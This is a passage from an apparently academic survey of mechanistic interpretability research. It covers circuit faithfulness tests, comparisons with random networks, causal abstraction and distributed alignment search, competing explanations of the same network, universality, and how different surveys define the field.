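These tests are strict, and a circuit that fails them can still be informative. The indirect-object and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and half of the edges from the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passes also need some caution, because a circuit passes equivalence or independence when the test does not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real problems.

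Their results also cast doubt on necessity scores. When they used activations from altered prompts as replacements, ablating either the indirect-object circuit or the year circuit alone did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so a large drop after removing a circuit may partly reflect the choice of replacement.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits shows whether a researcher has picked better components than chance would. Researchers can also compare the trained network with networks that have random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a standard check. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some areas of the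 salmon's brain seemed to respond because the usual analysis tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests.

To check an interpretability result, the researcher applies the whole method to B copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network:

> p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks have a faithfulness score at least as high as the trained network's, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them scores that high.

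Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes on BERT with probes on random versions of it. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and much of that survives a pass through random layers. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add to what was already in the input.

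A third test kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 160M and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained model's final layers explained clearly more. Here the test supports the claim that the model builds up geographical information as it processes the text.

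The comparison is informative only if it is hard to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, and compares them with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time is an easier test, which every concept in the study passed. Any smooth pattern stands out against shuffled values, even if training did not produce it.

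Passing a test against random networks rules out only the possibility that random networks score just as well. The circuit made of A and D would easily pass, but it would still be wrong to say that the model depends on A.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures the effect of an intervention, but we need the identification assumptions to attribute that effect to one mechanism rather than another. The circuit made of A and D has a perfect sufficiency score. To conclude that the model relies on A, we also have to assume that there is no other route to the answer, and in this case there is one.

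Lin and Liu looked for sections on identification assumptions and found none. They also checked whether papers offered a validation score in place of such assumptions. In their first audit, five of the ten papers did so and three did so partly. The other two, which kept validation scores and assumptions separate, were both about how interpretability methods fail. In the audit of 30 papers, 19 or 26 offered a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

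That count is uncertain because agreement between the coders was low. Their kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 on this question and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but vague coding rules would also lower agreement. The count is also limited because Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and the coders did not read them in full.

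The first audit is also too harsh in at least one case. It records no test in "Interpretability in the Wild" that could have counted against the paper's claims, although the paper's own completeness test did count against them. The paper didn't present completeness as a formal assumption, but it reported that the circuit was missing something.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that the requirement applies only to papers that make causal claims. The second is that it is too early for formal rules, and they reply that they don't prescribe a particular theory of causation. The third is that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. They accept this and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that evidence could contradict.

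### What the evidence supports, and on which prompts

Joshi and colleagues connect each kind of claim to the evidence it needs, using three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their refusal example has a version at each level:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
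| Intervention: changing activations changes refusal | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism |
| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak | The change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on others |

Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the counterfactual level, because it concerns what would have happened on a given prompt without the component. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one head ablated, whereas in medicine nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. But the researcher must still decide what else to hold fixed, since later layers may compensate for the missing head. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

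In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This figure comes from assigning each verb, such as "encodes", to one of Pearl's levels, so it partly depends on how literally authors meant those verbs.

The same reasoning applies when researchers extend a result to new prompts. Suppose all the positive texts in a dataset are about films and all the negative ones are about phones. A direction that separates them might represent sentiment or topic, and adding more such texts won't show which. The researcher needs some positive texts about phones or negative ones about films. More generally, a result should carry over if the evidence has ruled out other explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well but predict something different on the new ones. MIB tests a modest extension of this kind, using names and objects in its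 hidden indirect-object test that don't appear in the public data.

Joshi and colleagues think this explains why edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and why probes can fail on unfamiliar text. Causal inference has formal conditions for when an effect found in one population will hold in another. Joshi and colleagues have not yet tested whether researchers can use these conditions to predict which prompts an edit will affect before making it.

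## Can several different explanations fit the same network?

Several different explanations of a network can pass every test described so far. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence allows no other. To check whether an explanation is identifiable, researchers need a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and the most developed one is causal abstraction.

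### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher goes through three steps:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a high-level model, which is a small graph of variables. Here S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
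2. Choose an alignment, which assigns each variable a place in the network. Suppose S belongs to a group of hidden neurons, L.
3. Perform interchange interventions, which make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and compare the outputs.

Suppose the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing S = 3 with the second input's S = 9 changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the second input, saves the activations of L, and uses them to replace L's activations while running the first input. If L stores x + y, the network should also output 12.

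One swap is weak evidence, because the network would also answer 12 (1 + 11) if L stored y + z instead. If the second input is changed to (4, 5, 9), the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the y + z hypothesis predicts 15. Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the share of swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. This score, which the MIB benchmark also uses, is called interchange intervention accuracy, and a full causal abstraction requires 100% for every variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and proposes it as a foundation for the field.

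An explanation can get a perfect score without establishing the order of the steps. Suppose a network has three hidden units that hold x, y and z, and an output that adds all three at once, without first computing the sum of any two. The table shows what happens when we copy the values of two units at a time from a run on (4, 5, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3).

| Proposed first step | Units swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
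|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | First and second | 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | Second and third | 1, 5, 9 | 15 | 15 |
| x + z | First and third | 4, 2, 9 | 15 | 15 |

All three algorithms would score 100% on any set of inputs, so a researcher has to examine the individual units that supposedly hold the sum to discover the problem. Swapping only the first unit gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which would be impossible if the layer had kept x + y and discarded the two numbers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers this possibility for a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers. It tests five hypotheses at each layer: that the model has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

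### Distributed alignment search

The early versions of this method assigned each variable its own group of neurons, so they could miss a variable that the network stores along a direction that spans more than one group. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the values of the two units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

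| Input | Hidden units | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Suppose the first hidden unit stores the first input. Copying its value from the second row into the first should then make both inputs count as 1, so the network should answer "true". But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means "false", so the hypothesis fails. If we instead undo the rotation, the first row's hidden vector becomes (0, 1). Changing its first entry to 1 and rotating back gives "true". The network therefore stores the two inputs separately, but not in separate neurons.

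Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy. The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the rotation R:

> h′ = R⁻¹ (R h₁, with the chosen entries replaced by those of R h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two inputs. Entries that aren't assigned to any variable keep their values from the first input. The network finishes its computation from h′, and training changes R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's answer. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable.

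Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results reached 100% accuracy in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons found no alignment better than 60%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the data used to train the rotation and from the best of three runs. However, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, or chance, even though the method could rotate just as freely. The method therefore could not fit just any algorithm to this network.

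They also tested whether the variables they had found could be broken down further. In the small network, a second rotation could not extract the identity of the first object from the variable for "the first pair matches", so the network seems to represent the relation itself. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", scored 100%. But it split almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. Like the network that holds x, y and z, BERT had stored the inputs, and the layer had not necessarily worked out the relation between them.

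### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually stop once they find one explanation that passes. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead counted all the explanations that pass. A full count is possible only for tiny networks, so they trained small multilayer perceptrons on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

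The first of two strategies, "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons. For XOR, 85 circuits were perfectly accurate. Together they had 45,543 valid interpretations in terms of logical operations, or about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only outputs above 1.5. The interpretations of all the neurons have to fit together, which rules out some combinations, but evidently many remain.

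The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that match it under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings for the XOR network. More than one algorithm matched, and a single algorithm could match in several places.

These networks are so small that the numbers are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A larger task would test each explanation on more inputs, but a larger network also has far more candidate circuits and subspaces. The study does show that the tests researchers normally use don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when run exhaustively.

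### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations and similar linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction, when the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

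1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

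In outline, the match exists because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the map can convert each activation into the value the algorithm's variable takes for that input, and store that value in certain entries. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation for which the network outputs the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the steps of the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the resulting activation into an output.

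The proof shows that such a map exists but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps of different sizes. On the task of comparing two pairs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores its variables. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. However, accuracy for the algorithm based on the first object's identity stayed around 50%, probably because the maps were still too small.

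The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on choosing between "Mary" and "John". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Models of all sizes matched it perfectly before any training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy from the start. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, so these results go beyond it. Such networks can still match the algorithm because the score depends only on the outputs after a swap, and the map helps to choose the activations that produce those outputs.

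A map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with entirely different names. This suggests that testing on new examples is a useful check, since a map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. But the check isn't a complete safeguard. The maps worked on new sentences that reused names from training, so a researcher who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

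Interchange interventions were meant to improve on probes, which can find information that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues show that a powerful enough map can work out the answer by itself, just as a powerful probe can. The natural remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the test would miss any that it doesn't. If we allow all maps, the test rejects almost no explanation. Any restriction in between also assumes something about how networks encode information, so the experiment can't remove the need for such an assumption.

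Sutter and colleagues did find a hint in favour of linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. They admit they can't formalise this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

### How does a network combine permutations?

The rival explanations so far have come from systematic searches, but in one case separate groups of researchers studied the same kind of network and disagreed about what it does. The network receives two permutations, or ways to shuffle five cards, out of 120 possible ones. It outputs the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The network has one hidden layer and learns the task perfectly.

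Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that it multiplies matrices. Their account uses representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes operations such as shuffles as matrices. Hours on a clock give a simpler example. We can represent 9 hours as a rotation by 270 degrees and 5 hours as one by 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For shuffles a and b, with matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the proposed algorithm is:

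> ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)
>
> score for answer c = trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c has the same effect as a and b together.

The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two kinds of matrix accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logits: the sign, a single number that records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and a 4 × 4 matrix called the standard representation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden layer representing the combined standard matrix, the error rose from almost nothing to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the directions for the separate inputs did not increase the error.

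*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values before the ReLU. Each value corresponded to a coset, which is a set of shuffles that share some property, such as moving the card in place 5 to place 2.

One of their examples can be described with cards. A neuron helps determine whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. It assigns places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It then computes the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 1, minus the value of the place where the first shuffle put the card. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second moves it from there to place 1, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second shuffle fills place 1 from place 4 instead, the result is −2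 − 2 = −4.

ReLU turns −4 into zero as well, so this neuron alone can't distinguish the two cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4 in the second case. The card has moved from place 5 to place 1 exactly when both neurons output zero. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify the shuffle.

The same experiment can support both accounts because the standard representation carries the same information as a table of where each card goes. A neuron that responds only to the position of one card therefore lies within the directions that Chughtai and colleagues identified. Removing those directions would break the network whether it multiplies matrices or checks cards one by one. The small number of distinct values is more informative because it follows directly from the coset account, while there is no obvious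 reason to find it in a network that multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues' explicit account of how neurons do the multiplication also covered only one-dimensional representations, such as the sign.

In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a third description of these networks, meant to unify the two earlier ones. Stander and colleagues describe how hard it was to be confident in their conclusions, although this should have been one of the easiest cases to settle because the task has a complete mathematical theory and the network has a single hidden layer.

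### Do different networks learn the same thing?

The dispute also affects the evidence for universality, the claim in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's core hypotheses. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share an underlying algorithm but may build it from different representations.

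Their results count against the strong version. They trained 50 networks on shuffles of five cards, changing only the random seed. Most learned the sign and the standard representation, but some learned others, and the number of representations each network learned also varied. Simplicity didn't fully predict which ones a network learned, because networks sometimes learned larger representations when smaller ones would have been enough.

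As evidence for the weak version, Chughtai and colleagues found signs of their algorithm in every network they studied, across seven mathematical groups and two architectures, including transformers. If Stander and colleagues are right about the mechanism, these networks may share something other than matrix multiplication. The same mathematical structures keep appearing, so the regularities are still real. But researchers need to determine which algorithm each network uses before they can say that two networks use the same one.

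The evidence from language models is also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, but the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, the individual latents of sparse autoencoders vary more with the random seed than the subspaces they span. Yet GPT-2 and Pythia models appear to use different circuits to solve the task about Mary and John, so even weak universality may hold only within a family of models.

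### When do two explanations count as one?

Two explanations that differ only in wording don't conflict. To separate this case from real disagreement, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, adding x and y first is not equivalent to adding y and z first. A network that stores x, y and z fits both descriptions, but a network whose only hidden layer stores x + y and z fits only the first.

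Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They take two models and make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect its algorithm. They then ask whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If f is the proportion of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer:

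> congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

The score is 1 when f is 0.5, because the comparison doesn't distinguish the models, and falls to 0.2 when f is 0.9.

The first test of congruity used transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. On the task about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

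The method could let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a large one, without first describing either model's algorithm. But the earlier difficulties remain. To make the variants, researchers must already know which components lie outside the circuit, and the XOR network alone had 85 circuits to choose from. The similarity measure also depends on how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's, so the method makes its own assumption about how models encode information.

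### Choosing between explanations

Some explanations remain different under any reasonable definition. Méloux and colleagues suggest researchers could accept several of them if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. For the network that stores x, y and z, all three algorithms correctly predict the effects of their own swaps. This is enough for someone who only wants to make those swaps, but not for someone who wants to know what would happen if x changed by itself.

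Another option is to prefer the simplest account, treating simplicity as what philosophers call an explanatory virtue. But how simple an account is depends on which operations count as basic. XOR can be written as "A or B, and not both", or as "A and not B, or B and not A". If the basic operations are AND, OR and NOT, the first version needs four operations and the second needs five. If "A and not B" also counts as one operation, both versions need three. Simplicity is also hard to use as a guide when choosing between alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps reached high accuracy as training went on, which seems to be a reason to trust those maps. But the researchers know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map.

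Researchers can also set stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues point to proposals that require an explanation to satisfy several kinds of criteria instead of a single score. Hu and colleagues focus on experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. They describe a study of mice preparing to move, in which neurons on both sides of the brain signalled the coming movement. Each side might have maintained the signal alone, the two might have kept redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either experiment alone would have been consistent with more than one explanation, but together they suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other's activity.

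Hu and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis across random seeds and model sizes to see which parts of an explanation stay the same. If the components change but the algorithm doesn't, it may be better to explain the behaviour in terms of the algorithm. Repeating the analysis on the card-shuffling networks has shown which mathematical structures recur. Repetition alone can't decide between the matrix and coset accounts, because under both, the same structures should appear in every network. Deciding between them requires an experiment like the one on mice, with an intervention that should produce different outputs under the two accounts.

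## What do surveys count as mechanistic interpretability?

Surveys of mechanistic interpretability disagree about which research belongs to the field. Some surveys count a linear probe for parts of speech as mechanistic work and others do not, although they all describe what the probe shows in much the same way. The disagreement comes partly from different standards of evidence and partly from the word "mechanistic", which researchers have used both for a kind of method and for a group of people.

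### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two technical meanings and two cultural ones:

1. Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms through which a network's intermediate activations turn inputs into outputs.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
3. Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
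4. Broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

These meanings classify some of the work covered so far in different ways:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erasing part of speech from BERT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparing probes on real and random tags | No | Yes | No | Yes |
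| Testing outputs on chosen inputs | No | No | No | Yes |

The erasure experiment meets the narrow technical definition because it changed BERT's activations and measured the effect. But it came from natural language processing (NLP) researchers, not from the community that calls itself mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by how the lead authors entered the field, regardless of their methods.

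Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most early work, including the work on induction heads. This work explains how a model that has read A B A B A finds the earlier B, but not how it recognises the repeating pattern or how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict B. The indirect-object circuit comes closer, but it would probably also be excluded because it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained.

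### One label, two communities

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the series of articles that *Zoom In* began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Saliency maps then dominated interpretability research in computer vision, although researchers increasingly doubted their reliability.

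The term "mechanistic interpretability" was less informative for language models, because NLP researchers had been publishing studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016. They used probes, attention patterns, single neurons and sometimes interventions. They held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

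When Olah and his collaborators turned to language models in 2021, a second community formed around their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its members often came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, and many hoped that understanding language models would reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some argued against formal publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed.

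The two groups clashed once the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were ignoring earlier work, and one joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Most of the evidence for this dispute comes from such posts, which are better evidence of the irritation than of how much work the newcomers duplicated.

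Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how hard it had become to draw a technical boundary around the field. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, although two other groups had applied patching to neural networks in 2020, two years before that paper. But he classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic, even though the paper used patching to decide where to edit.

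NLP researchers have since adopted the label widely. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, half jokingly, that grants, prospective students and free pizza helped. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell this history but cite Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* for the idea that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe associate concern about catastrophic risk with the newer community, and describe the motives common to both as curiosity, social responsibility and a wish to improve their tools. The difference matters if a survey defines the field partly by the safety motive.

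### How the surveys define the field

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, do use it that way. They write that the field differs from other interpretability research chiefly in its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and its strong motivation towards AI safety. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, focus more on application. They object that earlier reviews treated the field as an observational science, and they organise theirs around finding components and changing them to improve a model. The table compares these two surveys with three mentioned earlier.

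| Survey | Key phrase | What it requires | Where it starts | What success would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | "human-understandable algorithms and concepts" | Reverse engineering that gives causal understanding | Features that can't be broken down further | A complete account of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode |
| Rai and colleagues | "any work that seeks to describe the internals of a model" | A description of internals | Features and circuits | Understanding the full model from its parts |
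| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | "translating them into human-understandable algorithms" | Study of inner computations, leading to a readable algorithm | Features and the neurons that encode them | An account of the network as an algorithm |
| Zhang and colleagues | "an actionable intervention discipline" | Practical use | "Interpretable objects", such as neurons, heads and SAE latents | A better aligned, more capable or more efficient model |
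| Barez and colleagues | "direct manipulation of model internals" | Work on internals and a causal claim | Any internal component or learned parameter | Evidence that helps with a safety task |

All but Barez and colleagues describe the overall goal as some form of reverse engineering. They differ more over what a single piece of research must do to qualify. Rai and colleagues have the least demanding criterion. They considered distinguishing bottom-up research, which starts from small components, from top-down research, which starts from high-level behaviour, but concluded that the two often blur in practice. They therefore adopted the broad technical definition from *Mechanistic?*.

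Surveys disagree on whether mechanistic interpretability is bottom-up or top-down. Bereska and Gavves call it bottom-up, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that a "top-down approach" unites its methods. The disagreement is probably about wording, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe researchers as matching neurons and circuits to parts of an algorithm and building upwards from there, which is what the other surveys mean by bottom-up.

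Barez and colleagues use a narrower definition, although their group includes Saphra and a co-author of the survey by Rai and colleagues. Evidently, the same researchers can accept different boundaries for different purposes. A beginner's guide can reasonably include every common technique, while a survey about whether interpretability makes AI safer has to separate evidence that supports an intervention from evidence that doesn't.

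The indirect-object circuit shows how much the standards of success differ. It comes close to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's ideal because it yields a readable algorithm, but it is a partial result by Bereska and Gavves's standard because it doesn't fully specify the computation. Zhang and colleagues would ask whether changing the 26 heads improves the model, and Barez and colleagues would ask whether the circuit helps with a safety task that simpler methods can't do equally well.

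### Five hard cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to methods near the boundary of mechanistic interpretability. The table below adds *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), which lists similar techniques but includes more kinds of intervention. "Not listed" means that a paper doesn't include the method among its techniques.

| Survey | Plain probe | Steering vector | Saliency map | Causal abstraction | Training-data attribution |
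|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Yes | No, concept-based | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rai and colleagues | Yes | As an application | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Yes | As an application | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Gradients, to locate components | Not listed | Not listed |
| Naseem | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Barez and colleagues | Only with an intervention | Yes | No | Arguably, but set aside | No, but covered |

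Only Barez and colleagues exclude probing without a follow-up intervention. The other authors include it, but several warn that a probe shows only what a classifier can decode. Rai and colleagues, for example, call probing results correlational. The choice of definition therefore affects which papers count as mechanistic interpretability more than it affects what anyone should conclude from a probe.

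Bereska and Gavves classify probing as concept-based when the researcher aims to find a high-level concept and as mechanistic when the aim is to uncover a computation. They acknowledge that this is "a nuanced distinction rather than a clear-cut line". Barez and colleagues' criterion, whether an experiment included an intervention, is easier to apply because readers can check it without having to guess the researcher's aim.

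A strict causal requirement would also exclude sparse autoencoders, one of the field's best-known methods. A sparse autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations gives no more causal evidence than a probe does. Bereska and Gavves class sparse autoencoders as observational, along with five of the other ten kinds of method in their taxonomy. Barez and colleagues still cover probes and sparse autoencoders in depth, because descriptive methods often help researchers choose what to intervene on.

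Work on steering vectors changes an activation and measures the result, so it meets both criteria set by Barez and colleagues. Bereska and Gavves instead class it as concept-based because it typically starts from a high-level concept such as honesty. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also separates concept-based work from mechanistic interpretability, but defines the field by the kind of explanation it gives.

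Steering meets Barez and colleagues' criteria for a mechanistic experiment, but they write that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism. An experiment can meet the criteria even if the explanation drawn from it is wrong.

**Saliency maps.** The surveys that discuss saliency maps exclude them because they connect inputs to outputs without explaining what happens in between. But the calculation closely resembles edge attribution patching, which researchers use to find circuits:

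> saliency of input x: ∂L/∂x
>
> score of internal edge e: (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Gradient-based input attribution and attribution patching both use the gradient of a measure L. The first takes it with respect to the input, and the second with respect to an internal activation. When that activation is a token's embedding, the two calculations are nearly the same, except that attribution patching also multiplies by the change in the embedding. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers who call their work mechanistic have taken up gradient-based attribution again, although Olah coined the term partly to distinguish circuits from it.

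**Causal abstraction.** Causal abstraction seems to meet the two criteria of Barez and colleagues better than most methods do, because its interchange interventions alter a network's activations and test a causal claim. Barez and colleagues call it "arguably mechanistic" but leave detailed coverage outside the scope of their survey because it needs a different theoretical framework. By contrast, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include two works on causal abstraction among their eleven milestones for the field, and Bereska and Gavves present it as a mathematical framework for the field.

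**Training-data attribution** methods look for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. One kind, influence functions, estimates how the model would change if an example had more or less weight in training. Barez and colleagues judge that these methods fail both of their criteria because they ignore the computations inside the network. The failure on causal claims is debatable, since the effect of an example on training is a causal question. Still, that effect explains where a behaviour came from rather than how the trained network produces it.

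Barez and colleagues include these methods anyway because they can complement work on internals. For example, a researcher who finds an odd feature might suspect that certain documents produced it and search the training data for them. Bereska and Gavves include some of this work under "exemplar methods", which they describe as finding inputs that strongly activate a neuron or layer. They put a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues in this category, while Barez and colleagues cite it for its work on influence functions.

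### Which earlier work gets credit?

A broad definition gives the field a longer history. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Elman analysed how the internal state of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence. In 1992, Giles and colleagues extracted finite automata, which are fixed sets of states with rules for moving between them, from recurrent networks. This turned a network into a readable algorithm nearly three decades before anyone called such research mechanistic interpretability.

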